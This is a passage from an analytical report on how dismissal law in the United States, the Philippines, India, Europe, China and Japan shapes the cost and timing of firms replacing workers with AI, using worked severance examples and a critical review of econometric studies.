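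Other proposals deal with what happens after dismissal. Many fund training, and one that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). None of these measures would require an employer to justify replacing someone with AI, and Congress had passed none of them by early December. Bills still pending when the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

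A few US states restrict replacing workers with AI in particular occupations. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) lists limits on replacing community college teachers in Illinois and nurses in Oregon. Another Illinois law allows only licensed therapists to provide therapy and restricts how they use AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. If AI may not legally do the work, the firm has nothing to gain by dismissing the worker, however low the dismissal cost. Unlike dismissal law, such a rule also protects vacancies and contractors' jobs. Few broader bills have become law, and governors in California and Colorado vetoed requirements for human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles.

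### Why employers may hide or exaggerate AI's role

Businesses are reluctant to blame AI for layoffs because they risk a public backlash, according to Bloomberg Government. A hospital or a bank may also worry that customers will trust it less. An employer gains nothing by ticking New York's box and is unlikely to get into trouble for leaving it empty, because an outsider would struggle to prove what motivated the layoff.

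Shareholders can give companies the opposite incentive. A company that has spent heavily on AI wants to show that the spending is reducing its costs. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may also prefer to talk about AI, because this makes the layoffs sound like progress. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the national count, told Bloomberg Government in 2025 that the need to justify technology spending might be making executives less reluctant to mention AI.

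This makes it hard to say which count is more accurate. The New York figure of zero is almost certainly too low, while the Challenger figure may include many layoffs that would have happened anyway. Even an honest employer can find it hard to say whether automation caused its layoffs. Suppose a company loses a tenth of its sales, dismisses 60 people and manages without them because the remaining staff use AI. Automation "contributed" to the layoffs, but the company might reasonably deny that it was a substantial cause. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

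In countries with stricter dismissal law, a court may test the employer's explanation for a dismissal. The furnace maker GHI lost a case in Bilbao because it couldn't prove that software was doing the dismissed draughtsman's work. An American dismissal is normally lawful whatever the reason, so a judge may never examine a false explanation unless it comes up in a case about something else, such as age discrimination.

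Data on AI layoffs would be less accurate if disclosing them cost employers money. The early California draft would have required 90 days' notice of AI layoffs and 60 days' notice of others, so attributing a layoff to AI would have cost up to a month's pay per worker. Many employers would then have given another reason. Grants for retraining workers displaced by AI could instead encourage employers to attribute ordinary layoffs to AI.

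### The Philippine price for labour-saving devices

In the Philippines, Article 298 of the Labor Code explicitly lets an employer dismiss workers because it has installed labour-saving devices, an issue that divided courts in China and Spain. The employer must notify the workers and the labour department in writing at least a month in advance and pay severance. NDV Law's *What are the monetary benefits given to an employee who is terminated* gives the amount as one month's pay or one month's pay per year of service, whichever is higher. A remaining period of at least six months counts as a full year, as Alburo Law Offices explains.

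Suppose a call-centre worker with six years of service earns 25,000 pesos a month. The severance pay is 150,000 pesos, rising to 175,000 after six years and seven months. If an AI system costs 10,000 pesos a month for the same work, the employer saves 15,000 a month and recovers the 150,000 in ten months.

The employer should also give proper notice. Under a 2005 Supreme Court ruling, an employer with a valid business reason that fails to give notice normally owes the worker 50,000 pesos in damages. For this worker that is two months' pay, so skipping one month's notice costs the employer more than giving it.

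The employer must also meet conditions that the labour department has set out in an order. According to laborlaw.ph's *Installation of Labor-Saving Devices*, the employer must actually introduce the equipment, do so in good faith and have a valid purpose, such as saving money or improving efficiency. It must also have no option other than introducing the equipment and dismissing the workers. *Employment 2025* (Pomoy and Consignado, 2025) adds that the employer must use fair and reasonable criteria to choose whom to dismiss.

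The condition about having no other option is hard to reconcile with the condition about purpose. A profitable call centre can always keep its staff and do without the AI system, so a literal reading would prohibit dismissals that Article 298 permits. A more sensible reading is that the employer must have no milder way to make the saving. If it has vacancies in another team, for example, a judge could ask why it didn't move people there.

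Philippine courts check redundancy dismissals for bad faith. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against SPI Technologies, an outsourcing company that had declared a manager's job redundant and then advertised a similar one. The case didn't involve AI, but a call centre that dismisses its agents because of a chatbot and hires new agents a month later would face the same objection.

Such a mistake can be expensive, because an illegally dismissed worker is entitled to reinstatement and full back pay. After 18 months of litigation, the call-centre worker's back pay would be 450,000 pesos, three times the lawful severance pay. The price of dismissal in the Philippines is therefore fixed only for an employer that can show it met the conditions.

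It is not settled whether a language model counts as a device. Gariando (2026), a law student's paper on AI in Philippine call centres, examines how Article 298 applies and whether the country needs special rules. The classification hardly affects severance pay, because redundancy, another ground in the same article, costs the employer the same. Dismissal to prevent losses costs only half a month's pay per year of service, but the employer has to prove the losses. A struggling call centre that adopts AI therefore has a reason to justify dismissals by its finances rather than by the technology.

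When a foreign client replaces its outsourced call centre with AI, the Philippine supplier has to find other work for its agents or pay their severance.

### India's permission rule

India's Industrial Relations Code, which took effect on 21 November 2025, requires factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers to obtain government permission before dismissing workers. The threshold was previously 100. DLA Piper's *New Labour Codes usher in a new era of compliance (update)* refers to "industrial establishments, particularly factories". Deccan Herald's *India's new labour codes* reports that companies with up to 299 employees can now lay off staff without approval, which incorrectly suggests that every larger company needs it.

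Indian law calls a permanent dismissal for business reasons retrenchment. A car-parts factory with 400 workers that wants to replace 20 quality inspectors with AI has to ask the government for permission and give its reasons. The government considers whether the reasons are genuine and adequate, along with the workers' interests and any other relevant factors. These criteria give officials considerable discretion, and the EU's Court of Justice rejected similarly vague ones in the Greek cement case. If the government doesn't answer within 60 days, the employer may treat permission as granted. A refusal normally stands for a year.

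If the employer dismisses the inspectors without permission, the dismissal is illegal and they keep their wages and benefits. If it has permission, it must give them three months' notice, or pay in place of notice, and half a month's pay for each year of service. It must also pay the equivalent of 15 days' wages per person into a new reskilling fund.

The threshold gives a growing factory a reason to adopt AI early. A factory with 295 workers that needs ten more inspectors could hire them and come under the permission rule, or buy an inspection system and stay below 300.

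### Why software staff may fall outside

Most software companies in India don't need state permission to dismiss workers, however many people they employ. The requirement covers factories, mines and plantations, and under Indian factory law, installing computers in an office doesn't make it a factory if nobody manufactures anything there.

Software staff may still have the ordinary protection against retrenchment if they count as "workers". PSA's *New Labour Industrial Codes* (2025) notes that the codes use "employee" as a wider term. The definition of "worker" includes people who do manual, technical or clerical work, but excludes those who are mainly managers or administrators. It also excludes supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees (about $200) a month, according to Chambers' *Employment 2026* (2026).

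The pay limit applies only to supervisors, so a well-paid programmer who spends the day writing code may well count as a worker. A team leader who mostly assigns tasks and approves leave probably doesn't, and has to rely on the employment contract. Courts decide by what someone mainly does rather than by job title.

A programmer who counts as a worker and has at least a year's service is entitled to a month's notice and half a month's pay per year of service. The employer must also contribute to the reskilling fund. For a programmer with six years of service, the total cost is four and a half months' pay. The employer must normally dismiss the most recently hired person in a job category first, unless it records a reason for choosing someone else.

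An employer can also hire programmers on fixed-term contracts, whose expiry doesn't count as retrenchment. According to DLA Piper, these employees receive the same benefits as permanent staff, including gratuity (a lump sum on leaving) after one year. *Modern Labour Rules for a Smarter IT Sector* (2025), a government note from the Press Information Bureau, presents flexibility as one of the codes' aims.

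The dispute at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, illustrates how little the permission rule matters to the industry. In July 2025 TCS announced it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2% of its workforce, mostly among middle and senior staff. Its chief executive blamed mismatched skills and difficulty placing people on projects, and denied that AI's productivity gains were the reason. Employee groups complained to the authorities that the company was forcing people to resign.

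The old law, with its threshold of 100 workers, still applied then, but its permission rule was also limited to factories, mines and plantations. Many of the people affected probably had managerial duties that put them outside the ordinary rules as well. TCS didn't have to prove anything about AI, but those who did count as workers would have had to prove that the company had pressured them to resign, because a voluntary resignation isn't retrenchment.

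### How the three approaches change the firm's threshold

The table applies the rules to the earlier worked example, with AI costs falling 30% a year. It counts notice as a full cost, as if the worker produced nothing during it, and leaves out legal disputes and voluntary payments.

| Rule | Cost after 6 years' service (months' pay) | Delay (months) | Cost after 20 years' service (months' pay) | Delay (months) |
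|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no WARN notice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States, with WARN notice | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Philippines | 7 | 3 | 21 | 10 |
| India, office worker | 4.5 | 2 | 11.5 | 5 |
| India, large factory with permission | 6.5 | 3 | 13.5 | 6 |

The cost of dismissal in the United States doesn't depend on length of service, so a firm has no legal reason to replace recent recruits before experienced staff. In the Philippines, dismissing the worker with 20 years' service costs three times as much, which protects long-serving workers but gives firms a reason to dismiss newer ones first.

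The last row applies only if the government agrees. If it refuses, the factory can't dismiss the inspectors even if AI could do their work for free, and must rely on attrition or offer them money to resign. A Philippine employer with a valid reason can always make the required payment once the saving is large enough. Rapid falls in the cost of AI therefore weaken the Philippine rule much more than the Indian one, although the Indian rule doesn't cover most of the office jobs that language models can do.

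Measuring costs in months' pay also hides differences in wages. An AI agent that costs $500 a month would save an American employer $3,500 a month by replacing a worker who costs $4,000. The same agent would cost more than the Philippine call-centre worker, whose monthly pay of 25,000 pesos is worth a little over $400. The Philippine employer would keep that worker even if severance pay were zero, and Article 298 would affect the decision only once AI cost less than local pay.

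## Whether strict dismissal law slows the adoption of AI

The worked examples in earlier sections predict that strict dismissal law delays AI substitution by anything from a few weeks to several years. No study seems to have measured that delay directly. Researchers have compared how many firms use AI under strict and lenient law, and they mostly find that fewer firms use it where the law is stricter. That is some evidence of a delay, but a firm can use AI without replacing anyone, and countries with strict dismissal law differ from the others in many other ways.

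### Less AI where collective rules are strict

In 2025, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to the Eurostat figures in Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The share was 42% in Denmark, 35% in Sweden and 16.4% in Italy. Adoption was higher where Coatanlem and Coste estimated lower restructuring costs, which were low in Denmark, somewhat higher in Sweden and very high in Italy. But three countries are very weak evidence, and Denmark and Sweden differ from Italy in many ways besides dismissal law.

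Canton, an economist at the European Commission, tested the link on a larger scale in an April 2026 working paper. *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (Canton, 2026), his July article in a Dutch economics journal, reports the main figures. He combined a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere with the OECD's score for how strictly each country regulates collective dismissals. He then estimated how the probability that a firm uses a technology changes with that score, controlling for productivity, industry, firm size, exports and how easily firms can find skilled staff.

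| | AI | Cloud computing | Digital security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter collective dismissal law | -0.095 | -0.019 (not significant) | -0.099 |
| Start-up | +0.171 | +0.098 | +0.093 |
| Fast-growing firm | +0.032 | +0.025 | +0.022 |

If the first row is for a one-point difference on the OECD's scale from 0 to 6, as is usual for such results, a firm in a country that scores one point higher is 9.5 percentage points less likely to use AI. That is a large difference, given that only about 13% of Dutch firms use it.

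Canton's explanation is that AI changes who does what, so firms often have to reorganise their staff to benefit from it, and strict dismissal law makes reorganising expensive. A firm can move its files to the cloud without changing anyone's job, which would explain why the law hardly affects cloud adoption.

The results by firm size support this. AI use rises with firm size everywhere, but more steeply in countries with lenient law, so the gap between countries is widest among large firms. A firm with 15 employees can rarely dismiss enough people at once to come under the collective rules, but an insurer with 5,000 easily can.

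The higher rate of AI adoption among start-ups is weaker evidence. Start-ups have few existing jobs to reorganise, but they also attract technically skilled founders and are more likely to use cloud computing, and some exist to sell AI. Any of these differences could also explain the higher rate.

### The trouble with digital security

The coefficient for digital security is slightly larger than the one for AI, which is a problem for Canton's explanation. A company that installs a firewall or requires a second password doesn't normally have to dismiss or retrain anyone. If dismissal law holds back only the technologies that require a reorganisation, the coefficient for digital security should be close to the one for cloud computing.

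Part of the answer may be that more firms use digital security than AI. A gap of ten percentage points is proportionally much larger if 20% of firms use a technology than if 70% do. But this doesn't explain why there is any gap, or why cloud computing, which is also common, has almost none.

Alternatively, countries with strict dismissal law may also have other rules that affect security software. German works councils, for example, must agree to technology that can monitor employees, and security software often records who opened which file and when. The security software coefficient would then partly measure workers' right to be consulted, and so might the AI coefficient. Or firms in stricter countries may be slower to modernise, though they should then have been slower to adopt cloud computing too.

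None of these explanations fits all three technologies well. Canton's result is therefore good evidence that firms in stricter countries use less AI, but much weaker evidence that the cost of reorganising is the reason.

### Comparing industries within the same country

Comparing industries within each country helps get around the differences between countries. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025, using a Eurostat survey of about 157,000 businesses. They reasoned that strict rules on hiring and firing should matter most in industries with high staff turnover. If such rules slow AI adoption, hotels, which have higher turnover than manufacturers, should lag further behind them in a strict country than in a lenient one.

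This design controls for anything that raises or lowers AI use equally across a country, such as national wealth or general enthusiasm for technology. Cette and colleagues used turnover rates from the United States because dismissal law might affect turnover in Europe. They also used policies from before the study period, so AI use is less likely to have influenced the law.

The main finding concerns whether firms use at least three of seven types of AI, such as text mining, speech recognition and machine learning. The coefficient on strict employment protection in high-turnover industries is -0.541 for this measure and -0.492 for an index that combines the use of all seven types. Both are significant at the 1% level.

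These coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the figures are spread. A rise of one standard deviation in the combined measure of strictness and turnover goes with a fall of 0.541 standard deviations in the share of firms using three or more types of AI. One standard deviation of that share is 11.03 percentage points, so the fall is about 6 points, which is very large compared with the average share of 7.6%.

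Suppose country A scores one point higher than country B on the OECD's scale, and yearly turnover is 10 percentage points higher in hotels than in chemicals. The estimate implies that the gap in AI use between chemicals and hotels is about 4.3 points wider in country A. It doesn't measure how much less AI country A uses overall, because the method removes all country-wide differences.

### How stable the estimate is

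Cette and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways. The sign never changes, but the size does.

| Version | Coefficient for three or more types of AI |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | -0.541 |
| 2025 only | -0.700 |
| Adding France and Czechia, without data on obstacles to AI | -0.445 |
| Leaving out Denmark | -0.425 |
| Using labour's share of output instead of turnover | -0.403 |
| Leaving out oil refining | -0.333 |
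| Using past policies that change from year to year | -0.193 |

Leaving out oil refining alone reduces the coefficient by more than a third, which is surprising because most countries have few refineries and one or two firms can change the percentage a great deal. The last row matters even more, because the coefficient falls to about a third of its original size when Cette and colleagues let the law and the other influences vary over time instead of fixing them at their values from before the period. In the example with hotels and chemicals, the gap would then be roughly 1.5 points instead of 4.3.

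The choice of turnover is also questionable because high-turnover industries in these data are mostly services and low-turnover ones mostly manufacturing. Anything that holds back service firms in countries with strict law, such as weak competition between them, could produce the same pattern. Cette and colleagues account for some regulations of this kind but can't account for all.

High turnover also gives firms a way to avoid dismissal costs. A hotel chain that loses a third of its receptionists every year can introduce automatic check-in and stop replacing those who leave. A chemical company whose staff stay for 20 years can't cut jobs this way. If firms wanted AI mainly to replace people, dismissal law might therefore matter least in high-turnover industries, where this study finds it matters most. The result makes more sense if the law affects AI adoption by making firms cautious about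 every change in their workforce, including hiring people with new skills.

The two studies disagree on whether firms under strict dismissal law are less likely to use any AI at all. Canton finds that they are, while Cette and colleagues find a significant link only with how many types of AI firms use. Their estimate for firms without AI points in the same direction as Canton's but is too imprecise to rely on. Buying one chatbot subscription rarely requires a reorganisation, so a link with the number of technologies seems more plausible than a link with whether firms use AI at all.

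### What the gaps would mean in years

Dividing a gap in adoption by the yearly rise in adoption gives a rough estimate of the delay. Among EU firms, AI use rose by about six percentage points a year between 2023 and 2025, so Canton's 9.5-point gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. The share of firms using three or more types of AI rose from around 3% in 2021 to 15% in 2025, about three points a year, so the hotel and chemicals example implies a delay of between six months and a year and a half.

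This is close to the delay in the earlier worked example, in which a French firm dismissed its workers about a year and a half after an American one. The match is partly luck, because the surveys count firms that use AI for any purpose, not only to replace people. The conversion also assumes that firms in countries with strict dismissal law will follow the same path a little later. If large firms there never reorganise, the gap could last much longer.

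### What else differs between countries

Canton's estimates use data from more than 12,000 firms, but firms in the same country all face the same dismissal law. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on the number of countries, and the OECD has only 38 members. Statistical methods, including Canton's, can allow for the similarity of firms within a country, but they can't separate the effect of dismissal law from that of another national characteristic that nearly always accompanies it.

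Computer use is one possible explanation for why AI adoption differs between countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, where the share using generative AI at work ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. The gap in AI use between occupations where it could help a lot and those where it could help little tended to be larger in countries where more people work at a computer nearly all the time, with a correlation of 0.88. After allowing for computer use, national productivity made almost no difference to this gap.

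Henseke didn't test dismissal law, so the study can't show that Canton is wrong. But a correlation of 0.88 leaves little for other national characteristics to explain, and Canton doesn't list computer use among his controls. If fewer people in strict countries work at computers, part of his AI coefficient may reflect that difference rather than dismissal law.

Management may also help explain why American and European workers differ in their use of AI. Henseke cites research that attributes most of the difference to the age and education of the workforce, the types of firm, and whether employers encourage staff to use AI. This weakens the case for dismissal law as a separate cause. The law may still slow adoption by reducing that encouragement, since employers who can't easily cut staff gain less from AI and have less reason to encourage its use.

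### The unions' reply

In 2025 the OECD's *Economic Outlook* said strict employment protection was "emerging as a potential key reason" why continental Europe lags behind the United States in high technology. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) disputes this. TUAC (2025) blamed weak consumer spending and the high returns that companies demand before investing. In a May 2026 brief, TUAC argues that American AI companies have easier access to venture capital, larger markets, stronger universities and more public research money. It adds that countries with very different levels of job protection often have similarly low AI investment.

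This is a better answer to a claim about who builds AI than to the question of who uses it. An investor deciding whether to finance a new model developer in Paris or San Francisco probably cares more about capital and talent than about severance pay. But an Italian insurer doesn't need venture capital to subscribe to an American model, and it can buy the same model as a Danish insurer.

TUAC's brief doesn't discuss Canton's paper, published the month before, and it predates Cette and colleagues' paper by three months. A shortage of venture capital can't easily explain their result, because such a shortage would have to hold back high-turnover industries more than others, and specifically in countries with strict dismissal law. TUAC is right that the evidence doesn't establish dismissal law as a main cause of Europe's lag, but its statement that employment protection "is not a driver of the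 technology gap" goes beyond the evidence.

### Whether job security helps firms learn to use AI

TUAC also argues that job protection can help firms adopt technology. People who expect to stay with an employer have more reason to learn its systems, and the employer has more reason to train them. High turnover can make it harder to introduce technologies that depend on experience. For instance, a claims handler with 15 years in the job is more likely than a new recruit to notice when an AI system has misread a policy.

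The argument requires strict law to lead to more training, and more training to lead to more AI adoption. Reasonable evidence supports the link between training and adoption. In Henseke's data, countries where more workers had received training in the past year were better at turning AI's potential into use, with a correlation of 0.49 after allowing for computer use. Cette and colleagues find more AI in industries that had trained staff in computer skills and employed specialists before the study period began.

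Henseke's results for individual workers are less clear. In suitable occupations, trained workers used AI more, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Henseke also controlled for education, the kind of work and how much influence employees had. Trained workers may use AI more because they already have jobs where it is useful.

Neither study tests the first step. Denmark is a reason to doubt it, because the country has some of the lowest restructuring costs in Europe and the highest AI use. Canton attributes the Danish and Swedish results to easier dismissal combined with generous social security and public help with finding work. A country can evidently support workers' skills without making dismissal expensive.

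Cette and colleagues may overstate the harm from strict employment protection, which would support TUAC's case. They hold training constant when they estimate the law's effect, so if strict law leads firms to train more, the coefficient for the law excludes the benefit of that training. The overall effect would then be less negative than -0.541.

How much smaller depends on the version of the estimate. In the main estimate, the harm is so large that the law would have to raise training by nearly three standard deviations to cancel it out, which is implausible. In the version with changing policies, a rise of about 0.6 standard deviations would be enough, which is still large but not absurd.

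### What happened with industrial robots

Economists asked the same question about robots before generative AI existed. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto's *Robots and Labor Regulation* (2022) studied 19 countries from 2006 to 2016 and found that industries adopted fewer robots where dismissal law was stricter. The pattern was weaker or reversed in industries that use a lot of expensive equipment.

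Their explanation is based on bargaining. When a carmaker has spent hundreds of millions on a plant, a stoppage is very costly, so workers who are hard to dismiss can demand higher pay. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It discourages the carmaker from investing, but it also makes robots attractive, because automation leaves fewer workers who can make such demands. Strict law therefore reduces investment in general while giving firms with a lot of equipment a particular reason to automate.

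Other studies have found more automation overall where workers have more power. Giorgio Presidente's *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* reports more investment in robots where institutions favour labour, especially in industries whose investments are hard to recover. Traverso and colleagues cite one study that found European firms with employee representatives were more likely to use automation, and another that links stronger unions to more robots. These studies measure workers' power broadly, not just the strictness of dismissal law, which may explain why they find a positive relationship instead of a negative one. Presidente's result for investments that are hard to recover supports Traverso and colleagues' view that the incentive to automate is strongest where a firm has a lot of money tied up in equipment.

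An insurance office has far less equipment than a car plant, so its staff can't bring expensive machinery to a halt. By this reasoning, strict dismissal law pushes the insurer towards AI less than it pushed the carmaker towards robots. But the insurer also risks less by adopting AI, because it can cancel a subscription after a month, while a welding robot is hard to resell. Both effects may therefore be weaker for office AI, and the robot studies can't show which one is larger.

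Traverso and colleagues also found that their results held for rules on whether a dismissal is justified but not for rules on procedure. This seems to conflict with Canton's result, since collective dismissal law in Europe consists largely of consultation, notification and waiting. Installation time might explain the difference. A factory can complete a four-month procedure while it waits for its robots to arrive, whereas a company that could start using a language model tomorrow has to wait for the procedure to end.

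### When American courts restricted dismissal

The best causal evidence comes from the United States. From the 1970s onwards, courts in many states created exceptions to at-will employment, for example by treating a statement in a staff handbook as a promise of job security. They did so at different times, so researchers can compare firms in a state before and after a ruling with firms in states where the law had not changed. National differences in wealth, technology or culture don't distort this comparison as they do one between Denmark and Italy.

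Traverso and colleagues summarise the main results. Autor, Kerr and Kugler found that firms used more capital per worker after the exceptions took effect, and saw signs that productivity fell. Earlier work by Autor and others found that the exceptions reduced local employment by up to 1.7 percentage points. Acharya and co-authors, however, found that stronger protection against dismissal encouraged innovation, probably because employees take more risks when one failed project won't cost them their jobs.

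More capital per worker is consistent with firms replacing people with machines, and it goes against the idea that dismissal law simply slows technology. But firms could also have hired fewer people and kept the same machines. If they had replaced workers with better technology, their productivity should have risen.

The innovation result is about invention, and a country can be good at that while its ordinary firms are slow to use new technology, as Canton notes of the Netherlands, one of Europe's leading innovators. The mechanism might still apply inside firms. An accountant who discovers that AI can do half of her work has little reason to tell her manager if she may lose her job as a result. Henseke finds that, in suitable occupations, employees with more influence over decisions at work use AI more, even after accounting for education and training. This fits the idea that people are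 more willing to adopt AI when they have some control over the consequences, although influence isn't the same as job security.

The American exceptions were also mild by European standards. They made some dismissals risky without adding severance pay, consultation or a redeployment duty, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a German social plan.

### Using AI is not the same as replacing people

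Suppose two law firms, one American and one French, each give a chatbot to 20 paralegals. The American firm dismisses ten of them within a year, while the French firm keeps all 20 and takes on more cases. Both firms report in a survey that they use AI, so the survey shows no effect of dismissal law, although the law may have saved ten jobs.

If the survey records slower adoption because the French firm avoids AI altogether, that also doesn't mean the law has saved any jobs. The firm might have used AI only to help its staff, and without AI it might even lose clients to a rival that works faster.

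Counting the types of AI a company uses, as Cette and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. A company whose staff experiment with three tools may count as a more extensive user than one that replaces an entire call centre with a single speech system.

So far, the link between AI adoption and job losses is weak. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence in Europe or the United States that employment changed differently in industries with more AI use. A 2025 review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, concluded that adoption had outpaced measurable effects on the labour market. In Henseke's survey, people who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than others to report that technology had removed some of their tasks. But Henseke found no clear sign that AI was responsible when comparing occupations across countries to isolate its effect.

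Most of Henseke's interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when employees mainly used chatbots to help with their own work. If dismissal law affects adoption mainly when AI can take over a whole job, surveys from that period would miss most of its effect. The estimates from 2021 to 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how dismissal law affects the adoption of AI agents that work largely unsupervised.

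### Reforms and rulings that could provide an answer

A convincing study would need a change in dismissal law that affects some firms and not others, at a time when AI can do a substantial part of the work. Italy's 2015 reform met the first condition by weakening protection in firms with more than 15 employees, but it came too early for generative AI. TUAC cites an OECD estimate that productivity in the affected firms rose by an average of 1% a year over five years, while the share of income going to labour fell by up to 0.7%.

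A more recent Italian change is better timed. In a judgment published in July 2025, the Constitutional Court struck down the six-month cap on compensation in firms with up to 15 employees. Researchers could compare firms with 10 to 15 employees, which might now have to pay more compensation, with firms that have 16 to 20, whose rules stayed the same. If dismissal costs slow AI adoption, AI use should have grown more slowly in the smaller firms after the ruling.

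The difference might be too small to detect. If 20% of firms use AI, a survey would need nearly 2,800 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of three percentage points. Comparing growth before and after the ruling would require about twice as many in each round. Judges may also continue to award modest sums against small firms, in which case the ruling would have changed little.

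The British reform due in January 2027 will let researchers compare workers within the same firm. Workers with between six months and two years of service will gain protection against unfair dismissal, which those with longer service already have. If employers then become slower to dismiss recent recruits in jobs that AI can do, but not in other jobs, and nothing changes for longer-serving colleagues, that would be strong evidence that the law affects AI substitution. Researchers would have to start counting dismissals well before the reform takes effect, because some employers may dismiss recent recruits while it is still easy.

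A court ruling such as the one in Zhou's case in Hangzhou is harder to use as evidence. Newspapers across China reported the ruling, so firms in other cities may have changed their plans too. It also applied an existing law, which many employers' lawyers had probably read the same way. Okudaira found that Japanese firms responded only to a court's long-run record, which suggests that a single judgment would have little measurable effect.

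Whichever change researchers choose, they would need payroll records as well as surveys. The records would have to show who left, whether they resigned or were dismissed, and whether the firm hired anyone to replace them. Researchers could then combine the records with data on each firm's AI spending to distinguish firms that postponed AI from those that adopted it and kept their staff.

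## Where job cuts go when dismissal is costly

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers and wants AI to do the work of 150 of them within a year. The handlers include 40 agency workers and 60 employees whose fixed-term contracts expire during the year. The other 900 are permanent employees, about 72 of whom will resign or retire in that time. The insurer can cut 150 jobs without dismissing any employee by ending the agency placements, letting the fixed-term contracts expire and leaving 50 of the 72 vacancies unfilled.

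Critics of strict dismissal law argue that it often moves job losses from permanent employees to temporary staff and to people who were hoping to be hired. They are right only if firms cut temporary staff and hiring more than they would if dismissal were cheap. There are plenty of examples of firms making these cuts, but it is much harder to show that dismissal law is the reason, because an American insurer, which can dismiss permanent employees cheaply, might do the same.

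If the insurer wanted to cut 300 jobs, these methods would eliminate only 172 in the first year. For the other 128, the insurer would have to pay people to leave, dismiss them or wait about two more years.

### Contractors and graduates in China

Some Chinese companies have been making small, unannounced job cuts, according to *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*, a June 2026 Reuters report in The Daily Herald. A contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou said the company had begun letting contractors go in March, after ordering staff to use an AI agent called OpenClaw. The company was also hiring fewer graduates. An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division expected gradual cuts and attrition there rather than one mass layoff.

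The cuts also affect people covered by dismissal law. A 22-year-old producer of very short dramas, who lost a job in February, said the studio had switched to AI-generated actors and sets and cut each production group to about ten people. But the producer was a recent graduate and can't have built up much severance pay, so even this dismissal was probably cheap.

Fear of the government may deter layoffs as much as fear of the courts. A senior manager at a financial technology company told Reuters that private firms would have to accept "some level of inefficiency" to avoid mass layoffs that could cause social instability. Reuters also says that companies need government approval to cut more than 10% of their staff, although Article 41 only requires them to report the plan. If managers also believe they need approval, they will be more cautious than the law requires.

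*AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* (2026), an October opinion column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes firms that freeze hiring instead of dismissing people. When someone leaves, the manager asks the team to use AI to cover the work for three months, and if nothing goes wrong, the post probably disappears for good. A personnel officer at an internet company said that three posts in one department had disappeared this way in 2026. A computer science graduate applied to more than 20 companies and kept hearing at the last stage that the post was frozen.

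The columnist blames the court rulings on AI dismissals. The rulings may have contributed, but the Hangzhou court publicised Zhou's case only at the end of April, after the contractor's company had started its cuts. The Beijing case had been public since December, so some employers may have reacted to it. Others may have found that not replacing people who left was the easiest way to save money.

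These sources don't measure how many jobs Chinese firms have cut in these ways. Reuters relied on nine workers' accounts, and most of the column's examples are anonymous. The column's figure of a 9% fall in junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI comes from a study of American firms. Citibank estimates that 9.6% of Chinese jobs are at high risk from AI, rising to 13.6% for workers in their twenties, but this refers to possible future cuts.

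Nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find a job in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), an NPR report. This is weak evidence that AI has caused a hiring freeze. China's economy is sluggish, and official youth unemployment, under an older definition, was above 20% in June 2023, when few companies could have replaced many people with AI.

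Some employers still dismiss people openly. Fortune's *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026) reports that a Beijing company laid off a software engineer and 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked whether AI could do coders' work. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. When enforcement is weaker, employers have less reason to spare permanent staff and let the cuts fall on contractors and graduates instead.

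A hiring freeze can also hurt the people dismissal law protects. According to Huxiu, Zhou still hadn't found a suitable job in October 2026, more than a year and a half after his dismissal.

### Paying older staff to leave in Japan

In Japan, many of the people who leave are older permanent employees whose employers pay them to go. The credit research company Tokyo Shoko Research counted 43 listed companies that together sought nearly 18,000 volunteers for early retirement in 2025, compared with 57 companies that sought about 10,000 in 2024. About 60% of the companies in the 2024 count were profitable. In September 2025, Mitsubishi Electric announced such a programme for employees aged 53 and over while forecasting record profits.

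Few of these companies gave AI as their main reason, so the figures show how Japanese companies cut jobs when dismissal is difficult but don't measure how many people AI has replaced.

The age limits make financial sense. Suppose an employer offers two years' pay to someone whose work AI can do for 40% of their salary. The employer then saves 60% of the salary and recovers the payment in 40 months. The offer saves money if the employee is 55 and would otherwise stay until 65, but not if the employee is 62 and would leave in 36 months. An older employee may also earn much more than a recruit, which makes the saving larger.

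These workers have more control than contractors whose agreements end, because they can refuse the offer, and Japanese law limits how hard an employer may press them once they have. Many will still accept because they fear being given a worse job if they stay.

Young Japanese people have so far had little trouble finding work. About 98% of the university graduates who wanted a job had one when they finished in spring 2025. Japan's working-age population is shrinking, so companies compete for recruits even while they pay older staff to leave. Strict dismissal law evidently needn't lead to weak graduate hiring if labour is scarce enough.

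### European firms that wait for people to leave

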